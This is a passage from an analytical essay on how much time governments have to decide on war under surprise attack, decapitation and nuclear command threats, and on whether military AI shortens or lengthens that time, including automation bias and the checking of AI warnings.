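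Leaders have good reasons to hesitate. Mobilisation is expensive, and it can frighten the other side into an attack that everyone wanted to avoid. False alarms also make people more inclined to wait. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its readiness because Egypt seemed about to attack, but Egypt did not. The officers who had been sceptical looked wise, which made the same signs easier to dismiss in October.

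On this account, leaders lose much of the time before the first shot, while they are deciding whether to believe what they have heard. Deciding faster after the attack would not recover that time. A government could gain more by taking small, reversible steps earlier, such as moving some units or calling up a few reservists, because these need less certainty than a decision to go to war.

Hindsight makes such warnings hard to judge, because historians study the ones that came before real attacks, and far fewer people write about similar signs that no attack followed. A leader who acted on every warning as good as those Meir received in September might have mobilised several times a decade. Betts did not think better analysis could eliminate the problem.

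Defence planners also speak of warning over much longer periods. Australia used to count on ten years' notice of a major conflict, but its government no longer does, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website. A country can lose those years of warning and still have days or weeks to decide in a crisis.

### How governments answer a violent opening

Premise 2 also assumes, without saying so, that victims answer a violent attack with violence almost by reflex. The crisis data give this some support. Wilkenfeld (1991), in *Trigger-Response Transitions in Foreign Policy Crises, 1929-1985*, found that governments mostly answered in kind, whether the trigger was violent or not. But they sometimes used violence against a non-violent trigger when they faced only a low threat or when their own societies were in turmoil. The pattern also weakened when the two sides were about equally powerful.

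Beardsley and colleagues tested 18 predictions about what makes a peaceful answer more likely, and the data supported five. A government was more likely to answer a non-violent challenge peacefully if the challenger had a strong military or many allies, or if the government itself had an ally with many other commitments. Such an ally presumably wants to avoid being dragged into a war.

Their most relevant result contradicted their prediction, and they label it speculative. Governments were more likely to return violence when the opponent had little at stake than when it faced a grave threat, such as one to its existence. The researchers suggest that both sides can risk exchanging violence when neither expects a total war. They found 36 crises with low perceived threat and violence at all three steps (the trigger, the response and the challenger's reply). Many were border disputes, like the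 firing between India and Pakistan in 2014.

If this holds up, tit-for-tat violence is most typical of small clashes, and leaders grow more careful as the danger of a large war rises. That is only mildly reassuring for anyone worried about reflexive decisions for war. Beardsley and colleagues recorded whether a reply was violent but not how long it took.

### Fear of being struck first

Fear of a surprise attack can also hurry a government that has not yet been attacked. If leaders believe that an attack is coming and that the side that strikes first will do much better, they have to decide before the enemy attacks, without knowing when that will be.

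In the classic analysis of this fear, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that would both prefer peace could persuade themselves to go to war. His example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to fire or is frightened of him.

In a simplified version of the choice, with invented numbers, leaders expect a war that they start to do 60 units of harm to their country, whatever the enemy was planning, and a war that begins with an enemy surprise attack to do 100. Continued peace does no harm. If they believe the chance of an attack is *p*, the expected harm from waiting is 100 × *p*. Striking first does less expected harm when 100 × *p* is more than 60, or when *p* is above 0.6.

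In general the threshold is the cost of striking first divided by the cost of being struck:

| Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Striking first pays once the believed chance of attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 150 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 75 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 60 or less | Never |

Schelling gives a more general formula that leads to the same answer by comparing the losses from two mistakes. A leader who attacks an enemy that was not going to attack loses 60 needlessly. Failing to strike an enemy that was going to attack adds 40 to the loss, the difference between 100 and 60. Leaders should therefore strike only if the odds of an attack are better than 60 to 40, which is a probability above 0.6.

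In the third row, a country has dispersed its aircraft or protected its command posts, so its loss from a surprise attack would be 75 instead of 100. Its leaders can then tolerate much more suspicion before they have reason to strike. This gives them more time to decide, even though the enemy's weapons are just as fast. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that a force that can survive an attack reduces the danger of wars that begin with a false alarm or a fear of being preempted.

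Whether the risk reaches the threshold also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of attack each day. At a threshold of 60 per cent, one such day does not justify a strike. But over nine days the chance of an attack reaches 61 per cent, so by this arithmetic leaders who expect the danger to last that long do better to strike on the first day. A long crisis can therefore be more dangerous than a short one, even if no single day looks alarming. The model leaves out the possibility that leaders expect to learn more by waiting or to reduce the danger through talks, and either would change the calculation.

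Schelling's main result was that mutual fear does not build on itself between calculating players who know each other's basic likelihood of attacking, though he had expected it to. Either that likelihood is high enough to make one side strike, and then both attack, or it is too low and both hold back. Fear does spiral when people act from nervousness. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened himself, and so on. Because this spiral comes from stress, more time to calm down might help.

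Schelling also noticed that a state can benefit from being less able to surprise its enemy. An enemy that knows it will see an attack coming has less reason to fear one or to strike early. Schelling thought a state might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

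Israel's choice in 1973 fits the model if we count political harm as well as military harm. By that morning Meir thought an attack almost certain, so *p* was close to 1, and she still refused to strike. She must have judged that striking first would harm Israel about as much as being struck, or more. Most of that harm would have been the loss of American support, which a purely military calculation would have missed.

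### How rare preemptive wars are

Preemptive wars are rare, which suggests that the fear of surprise attack does not regularly push governments into war. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found three among more than sixty wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He argued that even in these cases, states had other motives besides the fear of imminent attack. His explanation for the rarity is close to Meir's reasoning, that striking first hurts a state politically.

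Reiter counted wars, but the risk that matters to a leader in a crisis is how often governments expecting an imminent attack chose to strike first. A list of wars cannot show this rate, because it leaves out most of the governments that expected an attack and waited. Israel expected an attack in both 1967 and 1973 and struck first only in 1967. Two cases are too few to establish the rate, but they show how wars that start this way could be rare overall and still likely when a government expects an imminent attack, if such expectations are also rare.

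Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, agreed in *Causes of War* (1999) that few wars are preemptive in the strict sense, but he saw a greater danger in secrecy. He argued that states which value a first strike hide their strength, plans and grievances to preserve the chance of surprise. Their rivals then misjudge them, and diplomats have less information to work with. If he is right, the advantage of striking first can cause wars that nobody would classify as preemptive. Precautions may also help explain why Reiter found so few preemptive wars. The nuclear powers spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos so that neither side would feel it had to strike first, and that spending is part of the reason they have not fought a preemptive war with each other.

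These replies weaken the inference that fear of surprise is harmless, but they do less to show that it leaves no time to deliberate. Even when leaders went to war because they feared being struck first, they took days or weeks to decide. In 1967 the crisis ran for about three weeks before Israel attacked, and Brecher judged that its leaders would have been willing to wait another week or two. Chinese leaders argued for more than two weeks in October 1950 before their troops crossed into Korea. The governments of 1914 moved faster at the end, under deadlines they had largely set themselves.

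## What an attack on leaders or command systems does

The four governments surprised between 1941 and 2001 kept their leaders, but premise 2 also covers decapitation. Decapitation can affect the timing of decisions in three different ways, which people who worry about it often treat as one.

An attack on leaders or command systems fits premise 2 when it gives leaders who are still alive a deadline. A president who expects to be dead or out of contact in twenty minutes, and who believes that nobody else could order a reply, has twenty minutes to order one. If the leaders are already gone, the reply comes later, because it has to wait until somebody else has the authority and the means to give orders. Decapitation can also put pressure on the government planning the strike, which may know where an enemy leader is for only a few hours, while the victim may not know that anything is happening.

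### A few hours to hit Saddam Hussein

The American attempt to kill Saddam Hussein in March 2003 is a well-documented case of such an opportunity. *US Aimed for Hussein as War Began* (Woodward, 2004) describes Wednesday 19 March almost hour by hour. That morning, President George W. Bush gave the order for war in a video conference with his commanders. The plan called for two days of secret special forces operations. Heavy bombing would start at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, and the main ground invasion would follow that night.

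At about 3:30 that afternoon, CIA director George Tenet and defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked for an urgent meeting with the president. Iraqi informants had reported that Saddam's sons were at Dora Farms, a compound on the Tigris near Baghdad, and that Saddam would return there to sleep. The head of the CIA's Iraq operations told Bush he was about 75 per cent certain. In *CIA Had Fix on Saddam* (2003), an administration official called it "a target of opportunity" that might not reappear.

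General Tommy Franks, the commander of the operation, needed an answer by 7:15 p.m. so that two stealth aircraft could enter and leave Iraqi airspace before sunrise. Bush and his advisers talked for more than three hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Hands-Off President Jumps In*, and he gave the order at 7:12. They had asked whether an early strike would expose the special forces already in Iraq, whether Israel's defences were ready, and whether there were children in the houses.

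They had time to debate the attack but not to verify the intelligence behind it. Time magazine reported that the White House could not confirm much of what it was hearing. The informants had described a bunker, so the aircraft carried bombs that could penetrate one. A CIA officer who reached the farm five days later found an underground pantry but no bunker, and he wondered whether the CIA had mistranslated an Arabic word. Saddam survived. Dawn's *US bombed wrong targets, says Sahhaf* reports that his information minister later said Saddam had given a televised address within hours of the attack. Woodward could not establish whether Saddam had been at the farm.

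The opportunity brought forward the start of a war that Bush had already decided to fight. At least 31 special forces teams had entered Iraq by 1 p.m., before the urgent meeting. Without the informants' report, the bombing would have begun on Friday as planned, about a day and a half later. The political scientist Pfiffner, in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq*, can date Bush's decision for war only to "sometime in 2002 or 2003", and writes that no formal meeting of the cabinet or the National Security Council addressed whether to fight. Bush's ultimatum also affected the timing. He had given Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, and Franks had advised against striking before they ran out. ABC News' *U.S. Launches Strikes on Iraq* (2003) reported that the bombs fell about 90 minutes after the ultimatum expired.

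Dora Farms is evidence only that an opportunity can hurry leaders' choice of a day and a target. A similar sighting could conceivably lead an undecided government to strike, especially if its leaders thought that one strike might make a war unnecessary, as some of Bush's advisers hoped it would.

### Command as the weakest part of a deterrent

An enemy's command system can be a tempting target for longer than one night. The political scientist John Steinbruner explained why in *Nuclear Decapitation* (1981). He argued that American command was much more vulnerable to a Soviet first strike than the missiles, which were defence planners' main concern at the time. The United States had thousands of warheads in silos, submarines and aircraft, and no attack could destroy them all. It had far fewer command centres and communications links, and many of them could not withstand a nuclear explosion.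 Steinbruner estimated that fewer than a hundred well-aimed nuclear weapons could leave nobody able to coordinate the surviving forces.

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation of retaliation, and coordinated retaliation requires an order. If an attacker can prevent that order, surviving submarines deter less than one would expect from their number. Once war looks certain, one side may hope to escape the worst of the retaliation by striking the other's command system first. The other side, knowing this, has a reason to launch while it still can or to delegate launch authority beforehand. Vulnerable command systems can therefore push both governments to act faster, even when their weapons would survive an attack.

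Official studies from the same years support his description of the American system. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) quotes a declassified history in which an Air Force group called warning and communications "fragile" in 1979. A 1981 Pentagon report found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive and stay in contact with the nuclear forces, especially after a surprise attack. The system has improved since then, though a 2015 audit found gaps.

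How much this weakness should hurry a president depends on how long the damage would last. A missile submarine can stay at sea for weeks, so if technicians or surviving officers can restore contact in three days, the attack delays the reply by three days and the president had no need to fire first. The attacker also takes a great risk, because some crews might fire without orders and there might be nobody left on the other side with the authority to stop the war.

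### Secret access and the temptation to use it

A hacker who has broken into an enemy's command network can also lose that access quickly. Gartzke and Lindsay compare this kind of access with nuclear weapons. A government can reveal its missiles without making them much less dangerous, because the enemy has no good defence against them, but if it reveals a hole in the enemy's network, the enemy will close it. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. Such access is therefore hard to use as a threat. Its owner gains more by using it, and has to do so before a routine update or an alert technician closes the hole.

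Gartzke and Lindsay set out what might happen in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether the access is real and what the target knows. In simplified form:

| What the target notices | The attacker really has access | The attacker has no access |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War becomes more likely, because only one side knows who has the advantage | Deterrence works as usual |
| An intrusion it cannot fix | The attacker can extract concessions for a short time, or the target may fire before it loses more | The attacker can bluff, or the target may fire out of a mistaken fear |
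| An intrusion it believes it has fixed | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

A target feels pressure to use its weapons or lose them only in the middle row, where it knows or believes something is wrong. Gartzke and Lindsay think the case at the top left is more dangerous. The attacker knows it need not back down. The target believes its deterrent works, so it does not back down either and may raise the stakes. Its leaders are overconfident and in no hurry. If this is right, premise 2 does not describe the worst effect of a secret attack on command. A target that discovers its weakness might also compromise.

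The temptation to attack command systems also has limits. Disabling them achieves little unless the attacker follows up, since the enemy will repair them and expect an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War programme that included plans to block Soviet communications immediately before an attack. They know of it from documents obtained by an East German spy. They infer that such a programme made sense only as part of a strike that also hit the weapons, and that it would work only once. A government that used its access to enemy systems in peacetime would waste it, so leaders are tempted to use it mainly when they already think war is close. Gartzke and Lindsay reason from incentives and have no case of a war that began this way.

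Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that how easily anyone could gain this access depends on the shape of the network. A network with a few large hubs and few paths between them is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of the rest. A network of many small centres with several paths between them keeps working after it loses some of them, but it costs more. A deliberate first strike becomes more tempting as attackers grow more certain that they can disable the whole network.

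Governments keep nuclear command unusually centralised so that a rogue officer can't launch a weapon, and they accept the weakness this creates. By Schneider's reasoning, command centres are therefore the most dangerous targets for a cyber attack, but also the hardest to reach. An attacker would have to tap cables on the enemy's own soil or get close enough to intercept encrypted radio links.

Schneider considers corrupted data the likelier danger. Modern militaries collect information from many sensors and process it in a few large centres. An intruder who alters a little of it there could make operators distrust all of it. Crews on high alert might then panic or misread an error as an attack. Fear of such attacks could also lead a government to raise its alert level and hand launch authority down, which makes accidents more likely. Her argument is mostly theoretical too, and she acknowledges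 that studies of past cyber operations have found little escalation. (She also helped to run a wargame with 580 players that tested how people behave when their nuclear command is vulnerable.)

### How much time a president would have

In 2018 the US Congress asked for a study of how to give a president more time to decide about using nuclear weapons. Chambers, Warden and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a government-funded research centre, as *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019). They call a window of hours or a few days "constrained" and one of minutes "highly constrained", and ask why a president might want to act within either.

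| Purpose of using nuclear weapons quickly | Time available | Likelihood, in the study's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage further attacks after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon | Hours or a few days, with no fixed end | The most likely of the three |
| Destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it fires them | Minutes or hours with clear warning, otherwise uncertain | Most plausible against a smaller power such as North Korea |
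| Fire weapons before an attack destroys them or disables command | Minutes | The least likely |

Even in nuclear war, the popular picture of a president with minutes to decide fits the case that the researchers think least likely. They also stress that a president can always decline to fire and keep deliberating. The pressure to decide quickly comes from what the president expects to lose by waiting.

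Chambers and colleagues nonetheless call an attack on the national leadership the "most worrisome threat" to decision time. They mean cruise missiles, which can fly low, and hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre at high speed. The United States designed its warning radars and satellites mainly to detect ballistic missiles, so the president might get very little notice of these other weapons. If the same attack also threatened the nuclear forces, a president who did not expect to survive might feel pressure to order a launch at once.

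A few more minutes of warning would help here because the president could use them to escape, and a president who expects to survive has less reason to decide immediately. But in a large ballistic missile attack, the missiles' flight time limits how much warning is possible, and even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. The researchers therefore see little value in improving missile warning to give the president more time to think.

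They put more weight on signs that appear before a launch, such as unusual movements of nuclear forces or intercepted orders. Such signs could allow discussion to start hours or days earlier. A false alarm at that stage would do little harm, because it would lead to planning, not a launch. They also want faster ways to find out what an enemy's nuclear strike has done, so that this takes up less of the available time.

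The cheapest measure Chambers and colleagues recommend is to prepare the people who would advise the president in a nuclear crisis. Senior officials are used to hard decisions, but most have seldom practised for this one and would have to learn the procedures and vocabulary during the crisis. Chambers and colleagues propose yearly exercises, a handbook for conflicts with each nuclear-armed rival, and reliable links for advisers who are travelling. They also urge the government to make command and communications systems tougher, so that a president can absorb an attack and still order a reply. They would keep the ability to launch quickly because they believe it helps deter an attack.

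The study draws on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and the researchers admit that many of their conclusions are subjective. They also say that further research should involve more former senior political leaders. Having too few of them is a gap in a study of how political leaders would behave under pressure. The researchers' explanation of where the pressure comes from depends less on whom they interviewed, because it follows from flight times and from who is authorized to give the order.

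Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, and the president has to approve a specific strike in some detail. In almost all other American operations, the president sets objectives and leaves commanders to carry them out. An attack that removed the president would therefore disrupt a nuclear response more than a conventional war already under way.

### Successors and spare command posts

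If only one person can order a reply, they must do so before they are killed or cut off. Successors and backup communications extend that deadline until no one entitled to give the order can reach a force able to carry it out. That could be weeks later, or it might never happen.

Having a successor who could probably order a reply removes most of a president's reason to hurry, even though the president is in just as much danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president believes there is a 30 per cent chance of being killed in the next hour. If nobody else could order a reply, waiting that hour carries a 30 per cent risk of losing the ability to reply. If a successor could take over in nine out of ten such attacks, the risk falls to 3 per cent.

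In the United States, the vice-president is first in line to succeed the president, followed under the Presidential Succession Act by the speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. A long list helps only if the people on it are in different places. If five officials are far apart and an attack has an even chance of killing each of them, the chance that it kills all five is about 3 per cent. If they are all in one room that a single bomb can destroy, the chance is 50 per cent, and it would be the same with more officials in the room. This is why one member of the cabinet stays away when the president addresses Congress.

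Successors also need somewhere to work and a way to reach the forces. From 1961 to 1990 the US Air Force always had a command aircraft in the air with a general on board, in case an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. Today the United States has mobile command posts in the air and on the ground, as well as fixed ones. It also maintains a minimal communications network, the "thin line", designed to keep working during a nuclear attack.

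A lawful successor can still take time to gain control. When a gunman wounded President Ronald Reagan on 30 March 1981, the vice-president, George H. W. Bush, was on a plane over Texas. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters that he was in control at the White House and misstated the order of succession. Reagan was under anaesthetic for part of the afternoon, and nobody formally transferred his powers. The confusion did little harm because the United States was not under attack, but it lasted for hours even though the country had clear rules and working telephones.

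Reagan's case also shows why disabling a leader can cause more trouble than killing one. While a president is unconscious or cut off, the vice-president can take over only after officials agree that the president cannot serve. If an attack has severed the president's communications, officials may not know whether the president is dead, hiding or already giving orders through another channel. Extra communication links, and rules agreed beforehand about who acts when contact fails, do more to solve this problem than a longer list of successors.

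### When a threat to leaders sets a deadline

An attack on a country's leaders rushes their decisions only if they see it coming. If it is a complete surprise, the leaders it kills have no chance to make even a rushed decision, and the survivors are left with a vacancy at the top. A country can still retaliate after losing its leader, as Iran did with missiles after Khamenei's death.

Leaders who do expect an attack have a deadline only if their death or isolation would cost the country a response that it could not recover in time:

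| What the leaders expect after the attack | Effect on the time for deciding a reply |
|---|---|
| A recognised successor can reach the forces | The reply waits, probably for hours or days |
| Living leaders are cut off, but technicians can restore contact and the forces are safe | The reply waits for the repairs |
| Nobody will be able to command the surviving forces for a long time | The leaders have to decide before the attack arrives, or give authority to others |
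| The enemy will destroy the forces or take territory while nobody is in command | The leaders have a deadline, and the speed of those losses sets it |

How far ahead leaders see the danger also matters. If they fear an attack during a crisis that lasts several days, they can use that time to send successors elsewhere, test communications and discuss how to respond. Having the vice-president in a distant bunker can make it safe for the president to keep deliberating in the capital. With only minutes of warning, none of this is possible unless the government arranged it in advance.

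The Cuban missile crisis suggested that a government needs two to five days to think through whether to go to war in an unfamiliar situation. A threat to its leaders leaves much less time when the warning is short, nobody could take over, and a response would lose its value before command was restored. An all-out nuclear attack on the leadership and the nuclear forces comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In a conventional war, a country with intact forces and a working succession can usually still decide how to respond after losing its leader.

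## Where AI shortens the available time and where it adds to it

AI could help an attacker, which would leave the threatened government less time to decide, or it could help the defender notice an attack sooner and understand it faster, which would leave more. Premise 3, that AI makes surprise attacks and decapitation feasible, is about help to the attacker.

There are four main ways an attacker might use AI:

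| Use by an attacker | What reports from 2025 and 2026 describe | Effect on the victim's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking leaders | AI sorting the intelligence | Helps the attacker choose the moment, but does not change the deadline for a reply |
| Planning many strikes at once | AI speeding up thousands of strikes | Brings forward the deadline for any reply that depends on the forces under attack |
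| Breaking into command networks | Break-ins, without a reported role for AI; the warnings about AI are forecasts | Could cut warning time or delay a reply |
| Planting false reports | Fakes made with AI and without it | Changes what leaders believe about their deadline, and costs them time to check |

### Finding the leaders

Israel used AI to prepare its June 2025 attack on Iran. An intelligence officer who helped choose the targets said AI let Israelis sift quickly through large amounts of data, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). He had to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time. The sifting began about eight months before the attack. Israel also relied on spies, and its military and its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had been preparing for at least three years.

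More is known about how Israel followed Khamenei before the strike of February 2026. Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, relays a Financial Times report that Israel had hacked the city's traffic cameras years earlier. One camera showed where his bodyguards parked. Analysts compiled files on the guards' addresses, their working hours and the officials they protected. AI tools sorted this and much other data, which helped Israel track Khamenei to a meeting and made Israeli and US intelligence agencies confident that other senior officials were on their way. The CIA also had a human source.

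That confirmation may be AI's most important contribution. The White House had none before it bombed Dora Farms in 2003. A government that can quickly confirm a sighting can act on opportunities it would otherwise have let pass.

American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the operation who said the military had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, during the raid as well as to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did in the raid or the preparations. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

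It is hard to say whether any of these operations would have failed without AI. Soviet commandos killed the president of Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States captured Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in January 1990, both without AI. The strike in Tehran also depended on where Khamenei chose to be. He had reportedly retreated to a bunker during the war of June 2025, but in February 2026 he was in his compound in the middle of the city (Williams, 2026, *'Thought they'd never be caught'*).

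AI did not make the weapons arrive faster. The missiles hit the compound two hours and five minutes after the Israeli jets took off. Israel and the United States reduced the chance of a late warning by disrupting mobile phone service on the street, so that anyone calling the bodyguards would hear a busy signal. The tracking delayed the war. Berman relays a New York Times report that the two governments had meant to attack on Friday night but waited until Saturday morning to catch Khamenei.

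### Planning many strikes at once

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it had help from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and command information. Claude added a layer of reasoning within Maven, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

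This kind of speed can bring a real deadline closer. If an attacker can destroy most of a country's missiles in a day, the country has less than a day to use them. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 came close to this. Small drones that Israeli commandos had hidden inside Iran struck radars and communications, and more than 200 aircraft followed within minutes, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. Euronews reports that Iran's ability to retaliate was much weaker by the time it responded some hours later. Israel's June airstrikes destroyed about half of Iran's 3,000 ballistic missiles and 80 per cent of its launchers, according to ProPublica.

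But faster planning with AI probably helps an attacker least in the opening strikes, because an attacker who chooses the date can spend months planning the first thousand by hand. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in one morning in June 1967 without AI. Speed matters more after the first strikes, when the defender moves its surviving launchers and leaders. If the attacker can find them again within minutes, moving them gains the defender less time.

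In the later months of the 2026 war, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before American drones found them. One military analysis called this a "90-second war", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Each launcher crew had very little time, but Iran's government had months to decide whether to go on fighting. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still striking American forces in late November.

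AI Frontiers also reports that nobody has linked AI to the decision to start the war. In every case it documents, the people using AI had already decided to fight or were preparing to.

### Break-ins and false reports

Early in the June 2025 attack, Israel used its access to Iranian communications to send senior commanders a fake summons to a meeting in an underground bunker. Israeli jets then bombed the bunker and killed twenty people, including three chiefs of staff, according to ProPublica. A single message had gathered the commanders in one place, which months of tracking might not have achieved. ProPublica does not mention any use of AI in the deception.

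The warnings about AI and command networks concern what AI might do in the future. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems especially quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects AI to help with cybersecurity but also to give an adversary new ways to threaten command and control. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) focuses more on infrastructure such as power grids than on military command, but its advice to keep some non-digital backups would apply to both.

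A cyberattack that blinds a radar network shortens warning time, while one that cuts off the leaders mostly delays their response. In June 2025 Israel partly blinded Iran's early-warning system by striking radars with explosives and flooding the system with targets. Doing this with a cyberattack might be cheaper and harder to notice, but the attacker could be less sure that it had worked.

Fake recordings and images have already appeared in a crisis between nuclear powers. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes AI-generated audio that circulated after Indian strikes on Pakistan on 10 May 2025, in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields spread alongside it, faster than intelligence services could check them. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire that day, and the paper does not report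 that either government acted on the recording. But AI Frontiers writes that deepfakes have misled heads of state, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them.

A false report can persuade leaders that they face a deadline when they don't. Even if they doubt the report, checking it takes time, and so does checking the genuine messages that follow. An Iranian general who gets an urgent summons now has good reason to phone someone to confirm it first. The analyst Herb Lin describes three scenarios in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation, partly through disinformation and overloaded analysts, but they are hypothetical (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

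### What a defender could gain

AI can help a defender by detecting an attack earlier or by interpreting what it detects faster. The gains reported so far are mostly in analysing intelligence and passing on the results. According to the Washington Institute, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes intelligence about Iranian threats to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That could easily save an aircraft, but it is a gain in tactical defence.

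NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, has a system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Previously, each system kept its own picture. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that operators can now assess threats faster, but they do not give a figure for the time saved.

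Earlier warning would be most useful in the days before an attack, when AI might notice unusual movements of troops or missiles that analysts had missed. But better detection would not have persuaded Israel's analysts in 1973, who did not believe an attack was coming. Leaders might also trust a machine's warning less than an analyst's, or trust it too readily.

Faster damage assessment could give leaders more time to decide. Leaders who have just been attacked feel pressed partly because they don't know what has survived. If they learn within an hour that their submarines are safe and that the vice-president is in contact with the armed forces, they can wait. The evidence that AI does this well is thin. Both sides in Iran tried to judge whether each strike had destroyed its target or needed repeating, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that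 the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards.

AI could also prepare options faster. In a 2025 paper, Mishra and Reiner predicted that by 2029 or 2030, AI systems would generate and compare several courses of action in seconds. This would have saved Kennedy less than a day in October 1962, when his administration spent most of the week gathering information and reconsidering. A government without plans prepared in advance would save more time.

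### Whether machine analysis leaves people more time

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call it an illusion that AI in nuclear warning would give the president more time to think. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and a machine could save some of that time by identifying the launch faster than people can. But the paper argues that people have to check the machine's answer before acting on it, and that the checking may take as long as the machine saved.

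With invented figures, for an attack that gives 25 minutes' warning:

| Who does the analysis | Minutes for analysis | Minutes for checking | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, who check as they go | 10 | – | 15 |
| AI, with a quick check | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| AI, with a slow check | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| AI, with a very slow check | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| AI, and nobody checks | 1 | 0 | 24 |

Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons why checking an AI system's answers will be slow. Tests can show how often a system is right, but not whether a particular answer is right. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that a person would not make, and researchers can deliberately cause such mistakes. Finally, it is often hard to reconstruct why a system gave a particular answer.

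A good average record is surprisingly little comfort when the event is rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack has risen to one in a hundred, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be real. The same machine deserves very different amounts of trust on those two days, so somebody has to judge the political situation as well as the screen. (An enemy is probably also more likely to feed the system false data during a crisis.)

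In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that Petrov could overrule the system because he understood how it worked and knew that it could fail. An official who receives a deep-learning model's estimate that a launch is 94 per cent probable has no such understanding of the model.

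Amoroso and colleagues' argument is strongest against AI systems that give a conclusion without showing how they reached it. If the software identifies the satellite image that triggered its warning, an analyst can look at the image, and the check may take a minute. A government with two days to decide can easily take an hour to check an answer, but it also has less need of the minutes that AI saves. Those minutes matter most in the shortest emergencies, where checking takes up the largest share of the time.

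### Automation bias and pressure from above

The largest gain in the table comes when nobody checks the machine's output. People are prone to skip the check because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output despite warning signs or conflicting information. Time pressure and heavy workloads make this worse, as does fear of blame, because officials who overrule the machine and are wrong must answer for it personally, while those who follow it can blame the machine.

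The look and wording of an alert can have a similar effect. One of the papers in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) compares a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same event, but a leader who saw the red box would feel more hurried.

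Sometimes the hurry comes from an official's own superiors. Amoroso and colleagues discuss press investigations of Israel's use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source said the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. Another said he would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. This haste came from commanders who wanted people to keep up with the AI, not from enemy action. The governments of 1914 similarly imposed deadlines that no weapon required.

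A strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war may be another example. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not released its findings. People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

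These cases are about choosing targets, and a president has more advisers and more freedom to say no than a targeting officer does. The same bias could still affect a president's decision indirectly, if each official along the way had trusted the machine a little too much.

### A promise nobody has tested

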